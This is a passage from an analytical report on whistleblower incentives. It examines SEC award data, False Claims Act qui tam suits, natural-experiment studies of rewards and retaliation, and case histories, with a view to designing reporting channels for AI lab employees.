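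Not all of these people are insiders, either. The SEC counts anyone who reports a possible violation in writing, including investors and competitors, and 38% of the people it rewarded in 2024 were outsiders. The insulin pump engineer's tip would probably belong under corporate disclosures and financials, which accounted for 11% of tips in 2025, or roughly 3,000. That number is more relevant than the total to anyone designing a channel for AI labs, because outsiders usually can't see the problem there.

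### A few very large awards

The SEC awarded whistleblowers nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. In 2026 the total rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards. Smoak, whose firm represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency less generous than it used to be. Since 2011 the SEC has made more than 550 awards worth over $2.4 billion.

Single cases explain much of the variation. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reports an award of $279 million to one person, nearly half of that year's total. Without it, the average award for 2023 falls from $8.8 million to about $4.8 million. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024. In 2026 one person received about a third of the money, in an award of more than $50 million covered by Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50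 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

Most awards are far smaller. Partway through fiscal 2026, Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. These figures imply an average award of over $3 million, compared with $1.25 million in 2025, which contradicts the outlet's description of the average as a historic low. But the typical award was small, and that should matter more than the average to an engineer thinking of reporting.

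The same article quotes Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, who argues that large awards are the key to attracting senior executives and that the SEC's small awards are "self-defeating". But the SEC has limited room to increase many of these awards. In 2024 it applied the presumption of a full 30% of the money collected for smaller awards about nine times in ten, so those awards were small because the sanctions were small. For example, a $500,000 award at 30% means that the SEC collected only about $1.7 million.

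Future awards will depend on recent sanctions, which look modest. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, of which $235 million counted as already paid through a separate case. If the agency collected all of the remaining $860 million and every case had an eligible whistleblower, awards would total between $86 million and $258 million, less than the amount one person received in 2023. Whistleblowers can also earn a share of what other agencies collect in related cases, so the total could be higher.

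A shortage of cash doesn't explain the fall. The fund that pays whistleblowers held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. It paid out $170 million that year, nearly three times what the SEC awarded, because payments can come well after awards.

### Denials and delay

The SEC posts a notice of every case large enough to qualify and gives people 90 days to apply for an award. Between October 2020 and April 2024, it denied 549 claims and granted 305, a denial rate of 64%. In fiscal 2025, it denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, a denial rate of 85%.

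This denial rate is for applications, so it is weak evidence of how the SEC treats tips. Anyone can apply after seeing a notice, including people whose information investigators never received or never used. Other applicants break the eligibility rules, for instance by telling another agency and never the SEC. Kohn calls some of the denials "overly technical", and such rules can be harsh on someone who gave good information to the wrong office.

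Part of the 2025 increase probably came from clearing old claims. The SEC made 198 preliminary decisions that year through a fast procedure for relatively straightforward denials. It also barred five people for repeated frivolous claims. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, found reason for "cautious optimism" in the same figures, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). SEC staff recommended 82 awards during the year, and some of these presumably contributed to the larger number of awards in 2026.

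Shorter periods are even less reliable. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter. The agency then made more awards that year than in either of the previous two years.

The SEC's 2024 and 2025 reports don't include waiting times, but the numbers of applications and final orders allow a rough estimate. The whistleblower office received 396 applications in fiscal 2024, while the SEC issued 163 final orders. If each order settles one application, the SEC would take about two years and five months to decide a year's applications at that pace. It worked faster in 2025, when it decided the claims of 323 people. Applicants can ask the staff to reconsider a preliminary decision, and the commissioners have 30 days to request a further review.

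All this comes after the investigation, so a whistleblower may wait many years between the tip and the payment. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, a $400,000 award that takes six years to arrive is worth about $335,000 today. The delay could matter much more than that modest loss suggests to someone who has lost a salary and has a mortgage to pay in the meantime.

### Who reads the tips

The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence, which is separate from the office that considers awards, reviews everything the public sends, including complaints from people who don't want a reward. In April 2024 it had 22 permanent attorneys. The SEC processed more than 40,000 complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2023, or about seven per attorney each working day, although accountants and market specialists share the work. Orrick (2026), a law firm, gives a record total of 53,753 for fiscal 2025,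 which would be nearly ten per attorney each working day with the same staff.

Most of these reports presumably need only a quick look. If each takes ten minutes to read, the serial filers' 12,000 tips in 2025 took about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one employee. If each takes an hour, they took a year's work for six employees. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, but this power does not cover people who only send many tips. The serial filers' tips are an example of Engstrom's worry that extra tips can leave less attention for good ones.

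The Los Angeles Times described a programme strained by its own success, with no growth in staff or budget. According to the SEC's letter to Grassley, the office grew from five attorneys on loan in 2011 to 16 attorneys in April 2024. Both accounts are partly right, because the office already had 16 attorneys in 2021 (13 full-time and three on temporary assignment), and the total was the same three years later even though the number of tips had risen sharply. It reached 18 later in 2024. Since then, the wider enforcement division has shrunk. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the division lost hundreds of employees over two years, though its director says this has not prevented a more "nimble" programme.

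The law professor Alexander Platt argues that the SEC leaves much of the screening of tips to the private lawyers who submit them. If he is right, an engineer who can't find a lawyer has a worse chance of being heard, however good the information. The SEC says that attorneys, accountants and other professionals review all tips, and that several layers of staff check each recommendation for an award. Its reports don't compare tips from people with and without lawyers, so they can't show whether having a lawyer improves the chance of being heard.

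The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that counts of cases and penalties are not the "most telling measures" of enforcement. That is reasonable, but outsiders have very little else to judge by when assessing whether the SEC overlooks good tips.

### A record year for qui tam suits

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department, 32% more than the previous record of 980, set a year earlier. Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, and brought the total since 1986 to more than $85 billion. Qui tam suits produced over $5.3 billion of the year's total, or 78%. Some of that money came from suits filed in earlier years, so dividing it by the number of new suits would not give the average recovery per suit.

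Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion, or 84% of the total. Everything else, including weapons, customs duties, pandemic loans and cybersecurity, came to about $1.1 billion. This is some reason for caution about copying the approach for AI labs, because it has produced the most money in an industry that sends the government a great many bills, and a dangerous AI model may not involve a government bill.

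The $6.8 billion may also exceed what companies eventually pay, because it adds settlements, which are agreements to pay, to judgments, which companies can appeal and which may then be reduced or overturned. The total combines cases in which the government intervened with cases that it declined and relators pursued alone, though the department says that both kinds brought "significant recoveries". Separate figures would help show whether the government picks the strongest suits or misses many good ones.

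If companies paid the whole $5.3 billion, relators could expect between about $800 million and $1.6 billion, given their usual share of 15–30%. Even the lower figure is 13 times what the SEC awarded that year, so the possible rewards are much greater under the False Claims Act, at least in total. However, relators normally lose their anonymity when the seal lifts.

The record number of suits does not mean that a record number of employees came forward, because some relators are companies that search public billing or loan data for suspicious patterns and have never worked for the organisations they sue. The department's announcement doesn't separate these companies from insiders or give the number of suits from repeat filers. Thirty-two such companies filing ten extra suits each would account for the whole increase of 317. There is no evidence that this happened, but the SEC's experience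 with two people is a reason not to rule it out. New opportunities to sue may also have contributed, since the department has made tariff evasion a priority and set up a task force on trade fraud.

### The Zafirov case

Most of this money depends on the outcome of *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, the Florida challenge to qui tam suits. *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026), a note from Littler, a law firm that advises employers, explains that Judge Kathryn Mizelle based her ruling on the Appointments Clause. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court has since thrown out that ruling.

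The litigation will probably continue. Other constitutional arguments are still open, and lawyers at the firm Sheppard predict in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* that the case will go to the Supreme Court. Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* describes a growing number of similar challenges that the decision may do little to stop.

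Mizelle's ruling does not seem to have deterred relators so far, since they filed a record number of new suits while it still stood. If the Supreme Court eventually agreed with Mizelle, the government could still bring its own cases. It opened 401 investigations in fiscal 2025, about one for every three qui tam suits. The loss would be less than $5.3 billion a year, because officials would find some of the same frauds without relators, but nobody can tell from these totals how much less.

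Lawmakers who want to pay AI whistleblowers could avoid this argument by following the SEC's design, in which government officials decide whether to bring a case.

### Smaller awards and more tips

Between 2023 and 2025, the SEC's average award fell by 86%, from $8.8 million to $1.25 million. Over the same period, tips from everyone except the two serial filers rose by about a third. It is unlikely that smaller awards encouraged more people to report. Perhaps people who reported in 2025 had heard about the $279 million award but not about the decline that followed. More fraud or more baseless complaints could also have raised the count.

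The totals show that a government can run a programme that pays out billions of dollars over 15 years and finance it entirely from sanctions. They also show that rewards that depend on fines are unpredictable. The SEC's yearly awards fell by nine-tenths in two years while the legal range stayed at 10–30%, so an insider who knows the percentage cannot easily predict how much a report will pay. An AI researcher would face at least as much uncertainty, because regulators have rarely fined labs.

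Kohn says that larger awards have a "fully documented" deterrent effect. The SEC's totals can't show this, because the agency offers everyone the same range of awards at the same time and deterred frauds don't appear in the data. A proper test needs a natural experiment, such as the appeals court ruling that changed how much relators were likely to be paid.

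## Natural experiments on rewards and job loss

Researchers have found natural experiments on whistleblowing in appeals-court rulings, state laws, increases in unemployment benefits and even press releases.

### Comparing two changes

Most of these studies use a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose courts in one region receive 100 qui tam suits a year until a ruling makes the suits more valuable, and 120 a year afterwards. The ruling may not have caused the whole increase, because fraud could have grown everywhere. Researchers therefore look at courts that the ruling did not bind. If suits there rose from 100 to 112 over the same years, the first region would probably have reached about 112 anyway. The estimated effect is

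(120 − 100) − (112 − 100) = 8 suits.

The subtraction removes permanent differences between the regions, along with anything that affected both equally. It doesn't remove the effect of an event in only one region around the time of the ruling, such as the arrival of an energetic prosecutor. Researchers must assume that the regions would have continued on parallel trends without the ruling. They can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without the ruling.

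### Three rulings that made suits more valuable

Dey and colleagues applied this method to their collection of 5,138 qui tam suits. The United States has 94 federal district courts, grouped into 12 regions called circuits, and a ruling by one circuit's appeals court binds only the district courts in that circuit. Three randomly selected judges hear each appeal, so the timing of a ruling should have little to do with how much fraud occurs locally.

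In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had intervened in the case. Elsewhere the department could veto settlements even in cases it had declined to join. The ruling let relators in the west offer a company a broad release from future claims in return for more money. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. In 2007 the neighbouring Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

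These rulings increased the sum that the relator's percentage might apply to, without changing the percentage itself, and settlements in the affected courts rose. Dey and colleagues stop counting the Ninth Circuit as affected in 2001 because its judges that year let companies challenge triple damages as excessive fines.

| Outcome | Estimated change after a ruling | Average per district and year |
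|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 6.9% more | 2.9 suits |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | 36.5% longer | 409 days |
| Suits in which the department intervened | 3.2 percentage points more | 18.0% |
| Suits that settled | 3.0 percentage points more | 18.5% |

The effect on filings is small. At 2.9 suits a year, a 6.9% increase is about one extra suit per district every five years. The estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 14%, and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Another version of the calculation, which examined the years around each ruling and left out the other two affected circuits, gave an increase of 10.7% that was significant at that level. But with only 12 circuits, three of them affected, the true margins of error may be wider than the published ones.

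Relators can file wherever the company does business, so some of the extra suits might otherwise have been filed in other courts. Dey and colleagues found no fall in filings elsewhere. They also note that suing in a distant court means years of travel for the relator and the lawyer.

### Better suits or more attention

Dey and colleagues found that when rewards were larger, the department took longer over claims and a larger share settled. They concluded that larger rewards had brought forward more valuable information. If the money had attracted mostly baseless claims, as critics of rewards would expect, the department would have dismissed these quickly and a smaller share would have settled.

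The 36.5% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The averages appear to count a district that received no suits in a year as having an investigation of zero days, and at least a quarter of the district-years have a zero. Because the calculation uses logarithms, a change from zero to 400 days counts as an enormous increase. If the rulings raised the share of district-years with any suit by just six percentage points, that would produce the whole 36.5% even if no investigation became longer. It would also explain perhaps half of the rise in interventions and settlements.

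Prosecutors may have changed their behaviour too. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the Justice Department could no longer veto a bad settlement without joining the case, so it had more reason to intervene. Dey and colleagues checked for this by comparing relators' suits with False Claims Act cases that the department had started itself. The effects were significantly larger for relators' suits, which is evidence against a general increase in prosecutors' efforts in those regions, but prosecutors may still have paid more attention to relators' suits in particular.

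Larger rewards probably brought somewhat more suits, and there is no sign that the extra suits were worse than the rest.

### Whether larger rewards bypass managers

Companies worry that rewards will lead employees to skip internal channels, and Iwasaki's model predicts this when the external reward is very large. Dey and colleagues could read court documents for 1,666 employee relators, 54% of whom described reporting internally before they sued. The rulings did not measurably reduce internal reporting. Plausible effects range from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a big decline is unlikely.

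About 31% of suits by people who went straight to the authorities settled, compared with 25% of suits by people who had told someone inside the company first, so going straight to the authorities wasn't a sign of a weak case either. Nine in ten of those who did so gave no reason for it in their court papers, and most of the others cited fear of retaliation.

Two effects could be cancelling out, though. A larger reward might tempt some employees to skip their manager, while persuading others, whose managers had ignored them, to sue instead of giving up. Employees whose managers fix the problem never sue, so court files can't show whether larger rewards reduce the number of internal reports that get problems fixed. Those are the reports a company or regulator would most want to keep.

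The same gap affects relators' accounts of how their employers responded. Among the 897 who had reported internally, 61% said the company ignored them, 10% described a cover-up and only 6% described an internal investigation. Internal channels may generally work much better than this.

### What happened to the relators

Dey and colleagues also followed relators after they sued. Of the 897 relators, 505 (56%) wrote that the company had fired them. The paper's figure is 37%, but that is a share of the 1,355 responses, and many relators listed several. In the same table, 275 relators (31%) described no retaliation, so about seven in ten described some.

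These are allegations in lawsuits, and relators can claim compensation for retaliation. People who have already lost their jobs also have less to lose by suing, so they are probably overrepresented. An earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found even worse outcomes, with 82% of 17 employee whistleblowers losing their jobs, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly altered.

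The career evidence is more encouraging, but it covers only 89 people, all from listed companies, whose profiles were found on a professional networking site. These people took about a year on average to start another job. That job was as good or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed and the remaining profiles gave too little information. Their latest job, an average of eight years on, was as good or better for 58%, and 42% had changed industry. People whose careers recovered may be more likely to keep a public profile, so these figures could be too optimistic.

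Only six of the 89 were senior managers. None moved straight into a job as good as the old one, and three became self-employed. That fits Engstrom's argument that senior staff have skills that are hard to take elsewhere, but six cases are too few to establish it.

The income estimate uses difference-in-differences to compare 86 of the 89 relators, each paired with a colleague of similar age who had held a similar position at the same company. Relators' income was 7.3% lower than their colleagues' in the year after filing and 8.6% lower over ten years, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

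However, the estimate is based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, not on their pay. A relator whose salary halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss, while one who moved somewhere cheaper to be near family would show a large one. If one relator in five moved to a neighbourhood that was 40% poorer and everyone else stayed put, the average would fall by 8%. So the estimate shows that some relators moved to poorer areas, but the average loss of earnings could be very different.

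The paper's abstract mentions "up to 1,168 whistleblowers" just before it gives the income loss, so readers could easily assume the loss applies to that larger group. But that group's average neighbourhood income barely changed, from $75,592 in the year before filing to $75,556 in the year after. The loss appears only when the researchers compare the 86 relators with their colleagues.

Relators were also 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a court judgment or a lien (a legal claim on property over a debt) in the first year. The yearly gap then shrank to about two points. Bankruptcy, divorce, traffic violations and criminal records did not measurably increase. Dey and colleagues note that they could not observe depression or anxiety, which would appear only in medical records.

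The full paper by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos shows middle managers' income falling by about 8% over five and ten years, much like that of ordinary employees. Their summary for a New York University site, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, instead states that middle and senior managers do not appear to incur substantial costs.

### What a relator can expect to earn

Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. They calculated it by multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a relator's share of 20%.

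This average is probably too low. The $3.8 million is already an average over every district and year, including the majority in which no suit settled, so multiplying it by the chance of settlement counts the failures twice. According to the paper's totals, 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion in settlements, or about $3.6 million per suit, including those that produced nothing. A 20% share of that is roughly $700,000 per suit, before lawyers' fees and any split between several relators.

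Even so, very few people had outcomes close to the average. About 27% of employees' suits settled, for $15.6 million on average, so an employee had roughly a one-in-four chance of a share worth about $3 million and otherwise received nothing. Those who received a share waited about four years after filing. Dey and colleagues conclude that rewards seem to compensate whistleblowers for their losses. That is true of relators as a group, but most relators received no reward. Some presumably had weak cases, and others may have been right but unable to prove it.

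A larger reward percentage would not help those people. An engineer who can't afford to lose a salary needs support that doesn't depend on winning the case.

### A softer fall after dismissal

Unemployment benefits provide this kind of help, although governments do not design them for whistleblowers. US benefits vary by state, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in them to test whether people report more when losing a job would cost them less. In the inequality, higher benefits reduce *L*, the loss from retaliation, and leave the reward unchanged.

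After large increases in benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This supports the explanation that higher benefits made employees less afraid of being dismissed for complaining. If work had simply become more dangerous at the same time, it would be less clear why complaints rose mainly where employees had more reason to fear their managers.

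Increases in unemployment benefits may be small compared with the total cost of dismissal. If a state raises benefits by $100 a week for 26 weeks, a dismissed worker gets an extra $2,600, less than 3% of the $97,000 lifetime loss in the worked example. If increases of roughly that size persuade people to report, they must worry a lot about the first few months without pay, perhaps more than about the decades of slightly lower earnings that economists model. Ordinary unemployment benefits would replace little of a well-paid AI researcher's salary, but a fund that covered a year's pay could have a similar effect on reporting.

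Laws against retaliatory firing provide related evidence. American employers can normally dismiss people for almost any reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that this exception substantially reduced injuries. They credit it with 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Because the exception also protects people who claim compensation, some of the improvement may have come from employers facing more claims.

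In a working version of their research, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) report that statutory protection also improved safety, but only when employers faced strong enough penalties for violations. A legislature that gives AI staff a right to speak up but sets a trivial fine for violating it should therefore expect little benefit.

### Publicity without payment

People may also stay silent because they have never heard of the channel or doubt that anyone will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied this at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA issued a press release when the penalty for a violation exceeded a threshold. They compared counties where a penalty triggered a release with counties in the same state where a penalty was below the threshold. The releases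 came with no new rewards or legal protection, so any change in tips should come from the publicity.

Tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15% over the following six months. Each release produced about 0.7 extra tips on average, or roughly 400 across the 554 releases in the study. Inspections prompted by tips increased by 14%, and violations and penalties by 21%. The extra tips mostly concerned the kind of hazard described in the release, which suggests that workers had learned what counts as a violation.

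The effect was concentrated in releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme, and releases without news coverage had no significant effect. The effect disappeared after about six months. It was also concentrated in states with high union membership, which Heese and Leonelli attribute to unions making workers less afraid of retaliation. If they are right, telling people about a channel works best where they already feel fairly safe using it.

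Injury rates in the affected counties were lower over the next two years. Heese and Leonelli attribute this to the extra tips, but a press release also warns other employers directly, so the tips may not explain the whole difference.

A 15% rise from a press release compares well with a 6.9% rise from larger rewards, given how little a press release costs. But the two figures describe different people and different kinds of wrongdoing, and one of the effects lasted only six months. It may be more useful for safety channels to know that workers sent OSHA more than a million tips even though OSHA pays no rewards. Many of those workers had a personal reason to complain because they were in danger themselves, whereas a researcher worried that a model could harm strangers years from now would have to rely more on conscience.

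### The savings to Medicare

Counts of tips and suits show whether people report more, but not whether reporting reduces wrongdoing, which is its purpose. Leder-Luis measured that effect in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. Medicare records every bill it pays, so researchers can use spending on a procedure to check whether providers changed their behaviour after a suit.

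Leder-Luis examined dozens of successful suits against hundreds of providers, in four groups based on the kind of fraud alleged. The difficulty was estimating what Medicare would have spent without the suits. Spending on treatments that attract fraud often grows in unusual ways, so no other single treatment makes a good comparison. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, a weighted average of spending on unaffected treatments that followed the same path before the suits. For example, if spending on a suspect procedure had for years matched the average of two others, that average afterwards is a reasonable estimate of what Medicare would have spent on the procedure without the suits.

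Leder-Luis adapted the method to allow comparison treatments from different years. If another treatment had grown in the same way five years earlier, Leder-Luis could shift it forward to line up with the suspect one. The saving is the gap between estimated and actual spending, minus any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

Medicare saved $18.9 billion over the first five years after the suits, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. The ratio of savings to settlement averaged 6.8 across the four groups, though it varied widely. If relators received 20% of the settlements, they earned about $380 million in total, or 2% of what Medicare saved.

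Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so it would be wrong to multiply all False Claims Act settlements by ten. A suit about a billing trick that hospitals use nationwide can deter much more misconduct than a suit against one clinic. Most suits don't settle, and many of those probably deter nobody.

The selection matters less for judging whether whistleblowing was worth the government's money. Leder-Luis estimates that whistleblowing cost federal agencies and courts less than $108.5 million in 2018. At that rate, the savings from these four groups would pay for more than 170 years of enforcement, even if no other suit deterred anything. This comparison leaves out companies' legal costs and any useful care that doctors stop providing for fear of a suit. Leder-Luis looked for harm to patients in one of the four groups, which concerned a treatment for spinal fractures, and found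 no evidence of it.

The larger uncertainty is what the government would have done without relators. Auditors might have caught some of these frauds eventually, or Medicare might have changed its payment rules. Leder-Luis states that the study takes the existing system as given and does not compare it with having no whistleblower suits. The study also can't show whether relators would have sued for half the share.

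### Whether rewards prevent fraud

It is hard to test whether the SEC programme deters fraud because, as Berger and Lee explain, it covered all listed US companies at almost the same time. State laws allow a comparison because only some states passed their own versions of the False Claims Act. These laws let whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting accounting fraud at any company in which the state's pension fund held shares, wherever the company was based. Lee compared companies that became exposed as states passed these laws between 1987 and 2010 with companies that did not, and found that exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

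Audit fees fell too, by about 5%, according to *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school. Auditors can be sued over frauds they miss, so lower fees could mean that they saw less risk.

When the SEC programme began in 2011, companies already exposed to paid whistleblowers under a state law had less reason to change than companies facing them for the first time. Berger and Lee compared the two groups. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that the newly exposed companies' fraud-risk scores fell by up to 22%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a study by Wiedman and Zhu with a similar finding. The study compared companies' accruals, the part of reported profit for which no cash has yet changed hands, with the level predicted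 from their cash flows, sales and equipment.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large companies commit fraud in a given year. If so, a 7% reduction would lower the number from 100 companies in a thousand to 93, and a 22% reduction would lower it to 78, either of which would be worthwhile.

These studies looked for warning signs in company accounts, such as unusually high accruals, inflated sales and overstated inventory, and none observed fraud directly. Managers who feared a whistleblower might have stopped cheating or switched to methods that the warning signs don't pick up. These measures still avoid the main problem with counting tips, because a company's accounts can look suspicious whether or not anyone submits a tip.

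### The existence of a reward and its size

The natural experiments have much more to offer on whether to pay rewards than on how much.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large companies and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a qui tam suit is usually possible, and 14% of those in other industries. The gap is large, but this is not a natural experiment, because health care differs in other ways. For instance, many nurses and clerks can see what a hospital bills for. The comparison also depends on a small number of cases, since employees exposed only 17% of the frauds overall.

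Dodd-Frank introduced rewards, stronger protection and anonymous reporting together, so a manager who became more cautious in 2011 might have feared any of these. Rewards and protection together probably reduce accounting fraud, but even the better studies can't show how much of the effect comes from the money.

Only the three appeals-court rulings provide much evidence about the size of rewards, and they concern people who could already expect a large payment if they won. The paper doesn't give the increase in a typical relator's reward, so readers can't use it to calculate how many more reports a 10% larger reward would bring. It also can't settle whether an AI programme should pay 10% or 30%, and it doesn't cover token payments, where the laboratory evidence on crowding out is most worrying.

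The studies of job loss are narrower, but in one way they are closer to the problem at AI labs: they concern physical danger rather than missing money, and the people reporting it could not expect a reward. They suggest that reducing what workers lose if they are dismissed increases reporting even without a reward. When a danger leads to no fine, this may be the only one of these methods available.

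A future AI law is unlikely to allow a clean test of its effect on reporting. Dey and colleagues had 19 years of lawsuits from 94 districts, and could only just detect a 7% increase in filings. With a handful of frontier labs and perhaps a few reports a year, even a doubling of reports could be due to chance.

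## Case histories and retaliation claims

When there are too few reports for reliable statistics, researchers can still ask whistleblowers why they reported, whom they told first and what they lost as a result. Many of those people are famous or won their cases, which makes them unusual even among whistleblowers.

### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They spent roughly 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources.

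| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| First report to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report to someone outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The lower end of each range counts only clear cases, and the upper end adds cases with missing evidence. Many people had more than one motive. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was about as common a deterrent (40–83%) as fear of retaliation (43–83%), although everyone in the sample still reported.

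The sample was drawn at random from lists of famous cases, which are not a random selection of whistleblowers. Cases become famous partly because something dramatic happened, such as retaliation. Suppose that 20% of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and that it makes a case six times as likely to become famous. There would then be 120 famous cases with retaliation for every 80 without, and a random sample of them would show a rate of 60%, close to what Beri and Baker found. The true rate could also be as high as theirs, but their data can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

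Fame probably explains much of the 83% too. If a manager fixes a problem after one conversation, no newspaper reports it and nobody adds the employee to a list of whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that all their whistleblowers succeeded in the end, and they tried to compensate by recording earlier failed attempts and looking at colleagues who kept quiet. These steps help with the history of each case, but they can't add the people whose reports led nowhere.

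With only 30 cases, the true share suffering retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the lists were representative.

### What relators say about money

The 27% with a financial motive is weak evidence that money matters little, because most of the 30 had no reward available to them. Beri and Baker note that only four used a legal process that could have paid them, and one of those four had filed a retaliation claim, which compensates for a loss and doesn't offer a reward.

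Relators are a better group to ask, because all of them could expect a share of the recovery. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 relators from 17 cases that drug makers had settled. All 26 said the money had not motivated them to take part. Eleven spoke of integrity, seven of public safety or altruism, seven of justice, and five of protecting themselves from blame if the fraud came out.

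Lawyers who defend companies did not believe Kesselheim and colleagues' conclusion. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismisses the work as a summary of conversations that the journal had presented as science. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, found the conclusion "difficult to accept" and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements with drug makers in a single month. Ven-a-Care was a business reporting on other businesses, so its earnings are weak evidence about employees. But the lawyers' suspicion is fair, and Kesselheim and colleagues warn that relators may have given the answer that made them look good.

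Even honest answers about motives would not measure the effect of a reward. Suppose an insider values reporting at $60,000 for its own sake but expects to lose $97,000 by it, and so stays silent. An expected reward of $50,000 would raise the total benefit to $110,000, which exceeds the loss, so they would report. They could truthfully tell an interviewer that conscience was their main reason, since it accounts for more than half of the total, even though they would not have reported without the money. Stated motives show what people care about, but the effect of a reward depends on how many people would have fallen just short of reporting without it.

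Only six of the 26 relators interviewed had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others decided to file after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends urged them to sue. The reward therefore probably had little influence on most of their first complaints. It may have mattered later, since a lawyer who is paid from the recovery has a reason to take on a client with no salary. If so, rewards work partly by making lawyers available, and asking relators about their own motives would not reveal this effect.

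Of the 22 relators who had worked for the company they sued, 18 said it had pressured them, at least eight described devastating financial consequences, and only two still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. Half of all 26 relators reported stress-related health problems. One who couldn't find work sold two houses and lost all their retirement savings.

All 26 relators won their cases and received money, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees. Their cases took an average of 4.9 years. Most thought the payment small for the time and damage involved, though 22 felt they had done something important. Relators who lost their cases presumably fared worse. But cases against large drug companies may be unusually long and bitter, and the four outsiders in the group reported no such problems.

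### One attempt after another

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, show that reporting is often a series of decisions, whereas the inequality used earlier treats it as a single one. They examined notes kept by Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people worried about wrongdoing at work. In 868 cases the caller had already raised the concern with someone. Of these callers, 484 had raised it at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times.

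Nine in ten first attempts were internal, usually to a line manager. The share going outside rose from 9% at the first attempt to 24% at the second and 36% at the third. Beri and Baker cite this pattern as a sign that their own sample is not too unusual, because their whistleblowers also moved from internal to external channels. But the levels are very different. Only about 18% of the British cases had ended with a regulator or another outside body, such as a professional association, when the notes stopped.

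Vandekerckhove and Phillips also recorded whether callers thought an attempt had worked. In the table, an attempt counts as promising if the wrongdoing stopped or the caller had confidence in the investigation.

| Whom the caller told | Promising first attempts | Promising second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Internal audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
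| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

Reporting to a manager looks hopeless in these data, partly because people whose manager solves the problem have no reason to phone an advice line. Comparing internal and external channels therefore understates how well internal ones work. Most of the promising attempts had also not yet stopped the wrongdoing. Of the 32 second attempts that went to a regulator, only two had.

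In 331 cases, the notes record how management treated the caller after the first attempt. Management dismissed 29% of these callers, punished 64% in some other way and supported only 7%. Even if no other callers suffered retaliation, 11% of all 868 lost their jobs and 35% suffered retaliation of some kind. The Public Interest Disclosure Act already protected whistleblowers in their country but didn't prevent these dismissals, though the notes can't show how many others it did prevent.

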